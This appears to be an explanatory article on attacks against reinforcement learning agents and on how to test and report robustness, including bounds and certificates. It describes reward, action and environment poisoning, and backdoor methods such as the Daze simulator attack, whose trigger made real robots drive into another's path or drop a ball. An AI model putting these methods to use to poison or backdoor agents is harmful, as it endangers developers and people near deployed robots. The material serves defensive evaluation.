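For example, suppose a learner models the reward as a straight-line function of speed and can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. A straight line is highest at one end unless it is flat, so the estimated reward is always highest at 30 or 70, or equal at all three speeds. No set of false rewards can make this learner rate 50 strictly highest. False rewards can make it rate 70 highest, so an environment can be robust against one target policy and vulnerable to another.

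The researchers checked the test on three simulated tasks, with target policies such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. Since these tasks aren't linear, they trained a network to find features that made each one approximately linear. They attacked 100 of the resulting environments that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, for up to 20,000 episodes each. The attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable environments, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. However, the same task could be classed as vulnerable or robust depending on which features the network found. The result therefore applies to a learner that uses those features, and the researchers don't guarantee it for the original task.

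An attacker may also fail because it can change only one thing. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between several learners and their shared environment. It sees every state, action and reward, and may be able to replace actions before they reach the environment, rewards before they reach the learners, or both. They define three levels of knowledge:

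| | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Full information | No information | No information |
| Target policy | Given, or calculated from the attacker's own reward function | Given | Not given |
| Attacker's own reward function | Needed only without a target policy | Not needed | Given |
| Measure of failure | Steps off the target policy, or the attacker's lost reward | Steps off the target policy, or the attacker's lost reward if it has a reward function | The attacker's lost reward |

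The gray-box attacker differs from the black-box attacker in knowing which behaviour would serve its purpose. A black-box attacker who wants to jam traffic, for instance, may not know which driving policy would do so.

Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its measure of failure grows more slowly than the number of steps, and efficient if the amount of tampering does too. They proved that in some environments a white-box attacker can't achieve both by changing only actions, or by changing only rewards if the false rewards stay within the normal range. Rewards far outside that range would work but would be easy to detect. The proofs cover attacks that depend only on the current situation.

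An invented example with one learner shows how this happens. A warehouse robot takes two steps per episode. Half of its episodes start at a depot, where it can take the ramp or the lift. The attacker wants it to take the ramp. The ramp earns a reward of 0.1 and leads to the yard, where unloading earns another 0.1. The lift earns 0.2 and leads to the main hall, where unloading earns 0.9. The other half start at a dock, from which the robot always goes to the main hall. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

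- **Changing only rewards.** The attacker can cut the lift's reward to 0, but the lift still leads to a total of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the ramp. To close the gap, the attacker would have to lower the reward in the hall or raise it on the ramp or in the yard. The robot will keep visiting those places even when it does what the attacker wants, so the attacker would have to pay for ever.
- **Changing only actions.** The attacker can send the robot up the ramp whenever it chooses the lift. Both choices then earn 0.2, and the robot has no reason to prefer the ramp. No worse action is available to substitute.
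- **Changing both.** The attacker sends the robot up the ramp and also reports a reward of 0 for that step. Choosing the lift now earns 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, while choosing the ramp earns 0.2. The attacker doesn't need to change anything when the robot chooses the ramp.

The third attack, a mixed attack, requires knowing only the target action, not the environment. Liu and Lai proved that it works for a gray-box attacker against any number of learners whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, as long as the target actions always earn some reward. If each of m learners has a regret of at most G and the smallest reward for a target action is R_min, the learners leave the target policy at most m · G / R_min times on average, and the attack's cost is at most twice that number. For one robot with a regret of 100 and R_min = 0.1, the limits are 1,000 departures from the target policy and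 a cost of 2,000.

Capability can therefore limit an attack more than knowledge does. If a fully informed attacker fails to poison a system by altering its rewards, that does not show that the system would withstand a contractor who knows much less but can alter both rewards and actions.

Full information helps an attacker tell whether one kind of change will be enough. For example, changing only actions works if every state offers an alternative that is worse than the target for all the learners. A gray-box attacker can't check this in advance, so it must be able to make both kinds of change to be sure of succeeding.

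The black-box attacker must first find out which policy to aim for. In the early episodes, it chooses every action itself and reports a reward of 1 each time. It then uses the mixed attack to impose the best policy it has found. Liu and Lai showed that, against the V-learning algorithm over K episodes, both the attack cost and the attacker's lost reward grow as K^(2/3) if exploration takes about K^(2/3) episodes.

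### Poisoning the environment

Some attackers can alter the conditions in which an agent trains, such as the wind or friction in a simulator, but can't change its rewards or actions. *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, 2023) tests a white-box version of this attack in which the attacker is also a reinforcement learning agent. The attacker repeatedly observes the victim's current policy, adjusts the environment, and lets the victim train for a while.

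The attacker compares two processes:

P_i(s′, a′ | s, a) = T_i(s′ | s, a) · π_i(a′ | s′)

P*(s′, a′ | s, a) = T_0(s′ | s, a) · π†(a′ | s′)

P_i combines the altered environment T_i with the victim's current policy π_i, while P* combines the original environment T_0 with the target policy. The attacker tries to bring P_i close to P*. This rewards the attacker both for making the victim follow the target policy and for keeping the environment close to the original.

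In Xu's experiment, the victim had to cross a small hilly grid, and the attacker could raise or lower the ground to change the chance that each move would succeed. After training under this attack, the victim chose the target action in nearly 100% of the target states. A white-box attack that changed rewards reached about 40%, and a stronger version that could also freeze some of the victim's Q-values reached 85%. All three attackers knew how the victim learned, so the difference came from what they could change and how well they used it.

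Xu also tested victims whose learning algorithm the attacker didn't know, by first training the attack on a substitute learner. The attacker still knew the environment's dynamics completely. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) removed that knowledge too. Its "double-black-box" attacker sees only the victim's states and actions, and can adjust the environment without knowing in advance what each adjustment will do.

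The attacker trains one network to compress a recording of the victim into a short list of numbers, z. Two more networks use z to predict the victim's next action and the next state, so z has to capture both the policy and the environment. A recording of the desired behaviour gives z† in the same way. The attacker then minimises

(1 − ω) · [1 − cos(z, z†)] + ω · ‖e − e₀‖ / ‖e_max − e₀‖

The first part measures how far the victim is from the desired behaviour. The second measures how far the attacker has moved the environment's settings e from their original values e₀, as a share of the largest change allowed. The weight ω sets how much priority the attacker gives to keeping its changes small.

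| | White-box attack | Double-black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's dynamics | Known | Estimated from recordings |
| Victim's algorithm and policy | Known | Estimated from recordings |
| Success on the grid | Nearly 100% of target states | Comparable |
| Time to train the attack | 69,537 seconds | 83,066 seconds |
| Time to carry it out | 29.5 seconds | 30.1 seconds |

On this task, the attacker needed about 20% more training time because it lacked this knowledge. Raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the changes to the terrain by about a quarter. However, training took 800 episodes with ω = 0.5, compared with 300 with ω = 0.1.

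Xu and colleagues also attacked agents learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The attacker taught them to hover near a flag instead by changing the wind. The attack took two rounds against a DQN agent and three against a PPO agent, with each round lasting 80 of the victim's episodes. An attack trained on a DQN agent also worked on PPO after three rounds, and on a simpler policy gradient method after ten. They counted an attack as successful when the similarity between z and z† exceeded 90%. Since the attacker's own network produces both, an evaluator should also check directly how often the spacecraft hovers and how often it lands.

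These results depend on the attacker having a lot of practice. Each of the attacker's training episodes restarts a victim and lets it learn again, so hundreds of episodes require hundreds of victim training runs. Few outsiders could repeat a company's training run that often, though they could practise on their own agents. The knowledge record should include how many training runs the attacker observed and whose agents were being trained.

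### Backdoors

A test for backdoors needs to measure the attack's success rate and the agent's return without the trigger. The success rate is how often the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when it sees the trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. If the return without the trigger is normal, ordinary performance tests won't reveal the attack.

The main methods assume different kinds of access. TrojDRL, an early method, inserts the trigger into some training observations and changes the rewards so that the attacker's chosen action gets a high reward. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a successor called BadRL, which saves effort by poisoning only the states that most influence learning. SleeperNets (2024) alters the stored data after an episode ends but before the agent learns from it. Q-Incept (2025) also alters stored data, using the rewards to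 estimate which actions led to high or low returns.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out that altering stored data often requires malicious software on the developer's machine. They propose an attacker who publishes a simulator instead. Many simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change rewards, and doesn't know what task the agent will learn.

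Their attack, Daze, works as follows:

1. The simulator adds the trigger to a small share of the observations.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator shows it the same state without the trigger and lets it choose again. Obeying costs nothing.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions.

Random actions earn poor rewards in almost any task, so the agent learns to obey the trigger. The researchers proved that the best policy in the altered simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy in the original simulator.

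The table gives success rates for PPO agents, and its last columns give the return of Daze's victims. The trigger appeared in 1% of steps in the three robot simulations (top) and 0.3% in the two Atari games (bottom).

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return with Daze | Return without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
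| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball to a table | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 466 | 477 |

On the Atari games, an attacker with no access to rewards did nearly as well as one with full access. On the robot simulations it did far better, but the two older methods were built for agents with a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. That adaptation may explain the older methods' low scores. Daze can also decide which actions the simulator carries out, which SleeperNets cannot do.

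The team transferred the intersection and ball policies to real robots. When the trigger appeared, the robot at the intersection drove into the path of another, and the robot carrying the ball turned sharply and dropped it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports a method with printable triggers that outperformed earlier backdoors on a real wheeled robot.

Securing the training run does not rule out a backdoor. In *PNAct* (2025), the attacker trains the policy and supplies it to a user who downloads it or outsourced the training. One of the attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) edits the parameters of a finished policy and needs no training data. The attacker must have the weights and be able to replace them, but does not need to know anything about how the developer trained the policy.

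## Turning test results into bounds and reporting them

In most white-box tests, the measured drop in return is a lower bound on the most damage an attacker could do, because attacks that nobody tried might reduce the return further. Reporting it as an upper bound would wrongly imply that no attacker could do more damage.

### What a white-box result bounds

Hold the victim, the environment, the capability and the perturbation budget fixed. Let A(K) be the set of attacks open to an attacker with knowledge K, R(a) the victim's expected return under attack a, and R₀ its return without attack. The worst-case return and the greatest possible degradation are

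R*(K) = min over a in A(K) of R(a)

D(K) = R₀ − R*(K)

An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so the set of available attacks, A(K), never loses members as the attacker's knowledge K grows. The greatest damage these attacks can do, D(K), therefore never decreases, and no attacker with less knowledge can do more damage than the best white-box attack.

A test does not compute that minimum. It runs some particular attack â, which is one member of A(white-box), so apart from sampling error

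R(â) ≥ R*(white-box)

R₀ − R(â) ≤ D(white-box)

The return measured in a white-box test is an upper bound on the worst-case return, so the measured degradation is a lower bound on the worst-case degradation, D(white-box). The test also gives no upper bound on D(black-box), the worst-case degradation a black-box attacker can cause, because D(black-box) and the measured degradation are both at most D(white-box), and either could be larger.

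The phrase "upper bound on degradation" is justified if the search is exact. The delivery car at the junction had three states and three observations to choose from, so solving the attacker's equation gave the greatest possible degradation, 28. The search is also exact for linear classifiers. If a classifier's score is w·x and the attacker can change each input by at most ε, the change that lowers the score most is −ε·sign(w), and one gradient step finds it.

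Biggio and Roli write that testing at increasing perturbation sizes ensures that performance should not drop by more than some δ if the perturbation is no larger than ε. This is true when the attacks are optimal, but an evaluator can rarely know whether they are when testing a neural policy that acts for hundreds of steps.

If the search for attacks was not exact, its result can accurately be reported as "the largest degradation found". Calling it an upper bound requires a proof that no allowed attack causes more degradation. Even then, the bound applies only to attackers who have the same capability and budget as the white-box attacker and know nothing that it did not.

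### Certificates

Some defences come with such a proof, called a certificate. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy receives it. Their attacker has one budget B for the whole episode and can divide it among the steps. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, then

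√(‖δ_1‖₂² + ‖δ_2‖₂² + …) ≤ B

Suppose the smoothed agent wins with probability at least p without an attack. Under any attack within the budget, it wins with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an agent that wins 90% of games, the guarantee is 78% when B is half of σ, 61% when B equals σ, and 24% when B is twice σ.

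The proof covers attackers who adapt to everything that has happened so far. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget B to change a single number in the first observation, so the problem reduces to comparing two bell curves whose centres are B apart. For a return with many possible values, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each value and combine the results.

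The guarantee assumes almost nothing about what the attacker knows, so one certificate covers white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers. The exception is that the attacker, who may know the noise from earlier steps, must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the next noise. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who can predict the output of the agent's random number generator.

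Kumar and colleagues estimated returns from 10,000 episodes and reported certificates with 95% confidence. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than an undefended agent's measured return under attack. The certificates did not scale to full games of Pong. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

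Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify agents against an attacker who can change every observation by an ℓ₂ length of up to ε. Over H steps, the total can reach ε√H. They offer three lower bounds on the return:

- The expectation bound starts from the smoothed agent's average return and subtracts √(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H/σ, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. If ε√H equals σ, it subtracts 80% of the whole range.
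- The percentile bound is usually much tighter. If ε√H equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack.
- The absolute bound requires a deterministic environment. For each state, the method works out which actions a perturbation of size ε could provoke. It then searches every sequence of events the attacker could cause and takes the lowest return.

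Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The returns under attack never fell below the certificates. They matched the absolute bound over a wide range of budgets, which means the attack had found the worst case there. On Pong, however, the absolute bound was above zero only for small budgets. Some training methods gave the same return under attack but very different certificates, so testing with attacks alone would not have distinguished them.

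Later work extends certificates to other attacker capabilities. For example, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers attackers who perturb either observations or actions.

An attack and a certificate together give a range for the worst case:

R_certified ≤ R* ≤ R_attack

R₀ − R_attack ≤ D* ≤ R₀ − R_certified

where R* and D* are the worst-case return and degradation. If a driving policy has a return of 200 without attack, 120 under the strongest attack found and a certified return of 70, the worst-case degradation is between 80 and 130. A better attack raises the lower figure, and a better certificate reduces the upper one.

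All of these numbers must refer to the same policy and budget. A certificate for a smoothed policy does not apply to the original policy run without noise. Budgets may also need converting, since an attacker who can change each of d numbers by ε at each of H steps can make a total change of ℓ₂ length ε√(dH). For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose observation has 111 numbers, a common test allows ε = 0.15. Over 1,000 steps, the total B is 0.15 × √111,000 ≈ 50. Setting σ equal to B would require noise more than 300 times as large as ε, and no useful policy could act on such observations. The best available evidence about Ant therefore comes from attacks.

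### Ant before and after a defence

Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended PPO agent and one trained with SA-PPO, a defence that penalises large changes in action. Sun, Zheng and colleagues later added the director-actor attack. The table gives averages over 50 episodes. A negative degradation means the agent did better under attack.

| Attack | Uses the policy's weights | Undefended: return | Undefended: degradation | SA-PPO: return | SA-PPO: degradation |
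|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5,687 | | 4,292 | |
| Random noise | No | 5,261 | 426 | 4,986 | −694 |
| Critic (value-guided) | Yes | 4,934 | 753 | 4,805 | −513 |
| Snooping, with an imitator | No | 3,668 | 2,019 | 4,079 | 213 |
| Maximal action difference | Yes | 1,759 | 3,928 | 4,662 | −370 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 268 | 5,419 | 3,412 | 880 |
| Learned adversary | No | −872 | 6,559 | 2,511 | 1,781 |
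| Director and actor | Yes | −2,580 | 8,267 | −1,296 | 5,588 |

An evaluator who ran only the critic attack on the undefended agent would have measured a white-box degradation of 753. That figure is not an upper bound even for black-box attackers, because the black-box snooping attack caused a degradation of 2,019. The true worst case is at least 8,267, about 11 times the critic attack's result.

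The same evaluator would also have misjudged how much damage the missing weights would add, because that estimate depends on which white-box attack is used for comparison. Snooping does 51% as much damage as maximal action difference, which pursues the same objective with the real weights, but 24% as much as the director and actor.

The order in which attacks were discovered mattered even more for SA-PPO. When the learned adversary was the strongest known attack, the defence seemed to reduce the greatest degradation by 73%, from 6,559 to 1,781. With the policy and budget unchanged, the director-and-actor attack's better search then raised the two figures to 8,267 and 5,588, so the reduction shrank to 32%.

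Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the return under an optimal adversary as an absolute lower bound on what the agent can receive. They also write that the strongest of their trained adversaries "determines the true robustness of an agent". But for SA-PPO on Ant, that adversary's return of 2,511 was at least 3,807 higher than the return under an optimal adversary.

### Why percentages mislead

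The director and actor cut the undefended agent's return by 145% and SA-PPO's by 130%. A loss of more than 100% is possible because returns can be negative. On Ant, a strong attack makes the robot walk backwards, which earns a negative reward.

The percentage also depends on where the developer sets the zero point of the return. Suppose episodes always last 1,000 steps and the developer adds 3 points to the reward at each step. Every return rises by 3,000, while the robot behaves exactly as before. SA-PPO's return now falls from 7,292 to 1,704, a loss of 77% instead of 130%, though the degradation is still 5,588. An evaluator who wants a fraction can divide the degradation by a fixed range, such as the 42 points between the best and worst scores in Pong, and state the range.

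Degradation can also mislead if it is reported without the returns. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, the director and actor reduced an SA-PPO agent's return from 3,632 to 2,512. They reduced the return of another agent, which had trained alternately with a learned adversary, from 6,157 to 2,576. The second agent did slightly better under attack and far better without one, but its degradation was about three times as large (3,581 against 1,120), so degradation alone would make SA-PPO look more robust. A report should give both returns along with the difference.

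### When the attack without weights wins

The undefended HalfCheetah agent had a return of 7,117 without attack. The director and actor attack, which uses the agent's weights, reduced the return to −356, a drop of 7,473. The learned adversary reduced it to −660 without using the weights, a drop of 7,777. Reporting 7,473 as an upper bound would therefore have underestimated the damage an attacker could do without seeing the weights.

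Chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the gap of 304. The standard deviations were 307 and 218, which over 50 episodes give standard errors of about 43 and 31. The gap is almost six times their combined standard error. More training or different settings might still have reversed the order.

A white-box attacker could also have trained the learned adversary, so the white-box result for HalfCheetah is 7,777. The result for each knowledge level should be the largest degradation caused by any attack that its knowledge record permits, including attacks designed for less informed attackers. The learned adversary needs the reward, for example, so the test for an attacker who has stolen the weights should include it only if that attacker can also see or estimate the reward.

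### Signs of a weak test

Biggio and Roli describe a cautionary example from research on malicious PDF files. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy for evading a nonlinear detector worked for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the detector's nonlinearity made it robust. However, the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and other researchers soon evaded nonlinear ones by following the gradient. The low success rate was therefore weak evidence about the detector's worst case.

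An evaluator can often spot a weak test from its results. The following signs all suggest that stronger attacks exist:

- **Random noise does more harm than a gradient attack.** On HalfCheetah, noise reduced the undefended agent's return to 5,486 and the critic attack only to 5,761. On the two-legged Walker2d, the returns were 3,007 and 3,424.
- **A less informed attack does as well as a white-box one.** On HalfCheetah, snooping reduced the return to 1,637 and maximal action difference to 1,836. That gap could be chance, but access to the real weights should have been a clear advantage.
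- **The return rises under attack.** Three of the attacks on SA-PPO in the Ant table did this. An optimal attacker could always show the victim the true observation, so it would never do worse than no attack.
- **The return is still falling when the search stops.** More gradient steps or more training for the adversary would probably lower it further.
- **A larger budget does less damage than a smaller one.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.
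- **The attacker never succeeded during its own training.** It had no successes to learn from, so its failure in the test is poor evidence of robustness.
- **The gradient ignores part of the defence.** The attack then targets a different system from the one under test.

A test without any of these signs can still be weak. When the learned adversary was the strongest attack on SA-PPO, nothing in its results showed that a later attack would cause three times as much degradation.

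### Recent tests of defended agents

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for a driving policy that cleans each observation in three ways and averages the results. One method adds random noise, another uses an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct normal observations), and the third keeps only the main patterns in the data. On a simulated motorway, the average reward was 30.63 without attack and 5.87 under FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. The defence raised the reward under attack to 18.38 and cut the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09.

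Mohan and colleagues computed the gradient from the policy alone and applied the defence afterwards, so their attacker knew the policy but not the defence. The attacker also took only one step. A white-box attacker could compute gradients through the autoencoder and the other filters too. The figure of 18.38 is an upper bound on the defended policy's worst-case return, and a stronger attack could push the return much lower.

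Giving the attacker more information can change a test result considerably. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) re-tested a defence that Sun and Zheng had published in 2024. In this defence, the agent keeps a list, called its belief, of all the true states that fit what it has seen and done so far, and chooses the action with the best worst-case value over that list.

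In the main test, the agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid. It lost 1 point per step, gained 10 for reaching the gold and lost 10 for hitting the bomb. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. Attackers could report the agent's position as any neighbouring cell. The agent's average return was −159 against three attackers that saw its true position but not its belief, and −435 against three others that saw both.

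The same test shows why a small degradation can be a bad result. For each of 500 training runs, Venkatesh and colleagues took the lowest return across 21 learned attackers and a run without an attack.

| Agent | Return without attack | Lowest of the 22 returns | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7 | −969 | 976 |
| Defended | −687 | −744 | 57 |

Attacks could lower the defended agent's return only a little, because the agent was so cautious that about 70% of its episodes without an attack ran to the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs, the agent's return was lower without an attack than under any of the 21 attackers. Every attacker could have matched that lower return by reporting the true position, so none of them had found the best attack in those runs. One reason may be that the researchers trained each attacker against one of three agents and then reused it on all 500.

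On a continuous version of the grid, a ten-step gradient attack lowered the undefended agent's return only from 4.08 to 4.06, while a search over 32 possible observations at each step lowered it to −20.75. On CartPole, a learned attacker never ended an episode during its training against four of the five defended agents. Venkatesh and colleagues called these results "vacuous" and did not count them as evidence of robustness. They also trained attackers with a reward that grew as the pole tilted, so that the attackers could learn before the pole fell.

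### Budgets, episodes and victims

Testing at a single attack budget can miss a sudden collapse in performance. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots performance against attack strength. The curve can show that the more accurate of two systems becomes the worse one under stronger attacks. In one of their examples, a defence that rejected unusual images helped a robot's vision system only against small perturbations.

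Venkatesh and colleagues tested defended agents on CartPole, where the maximum return is 500. Under attacks on the pole sensor, the agents averaged 500 at budgets of 0.025 and 0.05, 140 at 0.10, and 9 at 0.15 and 0.20. These averages come from only two training runs, but if the report had stopped at 0.05, the agents would have appeared unaffected.

The curve should have a separate line for each knowledge level, with any certificate below them. The true worst-case return can't rise with the budget, so if the measured returns are 160, 90 and 110 at budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the evaluator should report 90 for the last budget too, because the attack that achieved it is still allowed. It also helps to test one budget large enough to let the attacker show the victim anything. If the return there is higher than when the victim sees the same blank observation at every step, the attack is not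 working properly.

Sampling error depends on the number of episodes. For the learned adversary against SA-PPO on Ant, the standard deviation was 1,117, so the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 158. Quadrupling the number of episodes would halve the standard error.

Choosing the strongest of many adversaries introduces a different error, because the lowest measured return is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest return among 30 versions of Robust Sarsa and among 100 to 200 learned adversaries per agent. If 100 adversaries are equally strong and each one's average return has a standard error of 60, the lowest average will be about 150 below the true value by chance. The evaluator should select the adversary on one set of episodes and measure its effect on a new set.

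A learned adversary is itself trained by reinforcement learning, and that training may go well or badly. McFadden and colleagues found that two-thirds of the papers in their review did not deal adequately with variation between training runs. They recommend at least 5 runs, and preferably 20 or 50, with 95% confidence intervals. They also suggest measures that focus on bad outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few percent of episodes. An evaluator should report how much results vary across adversaries as well as the lowest result, because the variation indicates how easily a real attacker could match that result.

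Which agent to attack depends on whether the evaluator is judging a training method or a particular policy. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method, ranked them by their lowest return under four of the weaker attacks, and used the median agent for the final tests. Their figures are therefore typical of the method. A developer evaluating the policy in a product has to attack that policy, since another training run might have produced a much weaker or stronger one.

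### A completed report

In this invented example, a delivery robot has to dock at a charging station. The task is short and has only four sensor readings, so a certificate is feasible.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Victim | Docking policy 4.1, the version in the product, which adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4 to every observation |
| Return | 1 if the robot docks within 100 steps, otherwise 0; no discounting |
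| Capability | Change all four sensor readings at every step, but not the actions, the rewards or the agent's memory |
| Budget | ε = 0.02 for each reading (ℓ_∞), or at most 0.02 × √(4 × 100) = 0.4 over the episode (ℓ₂) |
| White-box knowledge | Every item in the knowledge record, including σ, but not the noise before the agent draws it |
| Gray-box knowledge | The weights of version 4.0, the simulator and each sensor reading in time to change it |
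| Black-box knowledge | Each sensor reading in time to change it, and whether the robot docks; 1 million steps of practice |
| Attacks | Black-box: learned adversary. Gray-box: the same, plus gradient attacks and the director and actor on version 4.0. White-box: all of these, plus gradient attacks, Robust Sarsa and the director and actor on version 4.1, with gradients averaged over the noise |
| Search effort | 50 learned adversaries per level, 30 settings for Robust Sarsa and 20 directors for each version attacked; 400 processor hours in total |
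| Selection | Strongest attack at each level over 200 episodes, then 2,000 new episodes for the reported result |
| Return without attack | 0.96 over 10,000 episodes |
| Return under random noise of size ε | 0.96 |
| Black-box result | Return 0.90, degradation 0.06 |
| Gray-box result | Return 0.88, degradation 0.08 |
| White-box result | Return 0.84, degradation 0.12 |
| Sampling error | At most 0.02 either way for each return, with 95% confidence |
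| Certificate | Return of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.946) − 0.4/0.4) = 0.73, where 0.946 is the lower 95% confidence limit for the return without attack |
| Range for the worst-case return | 0.87 to 0.92 at ε = 0.01; 0.73 to 0.84 at ε = 0.02; 0.35 to 0.61 at ε = 0.04 |
| Checks for a weak test | All attacks did more harm than noise; more knowledge and larger budgets both increased the damage; doubling the adversaries' training changed the return by less than 0.01 |
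| Conclusion | At ε = 0.02, the worst-case degradation is between about 0.12 and 0.23. Attacks stronger than those in the test may exist, but none within the stated capability and budget can exceed the upper figure, subject to the certificate's 95% confidence |
| Not covered | Poisoned training data, larger perturbations, physical obstacles and attackers who can predict the random noise |
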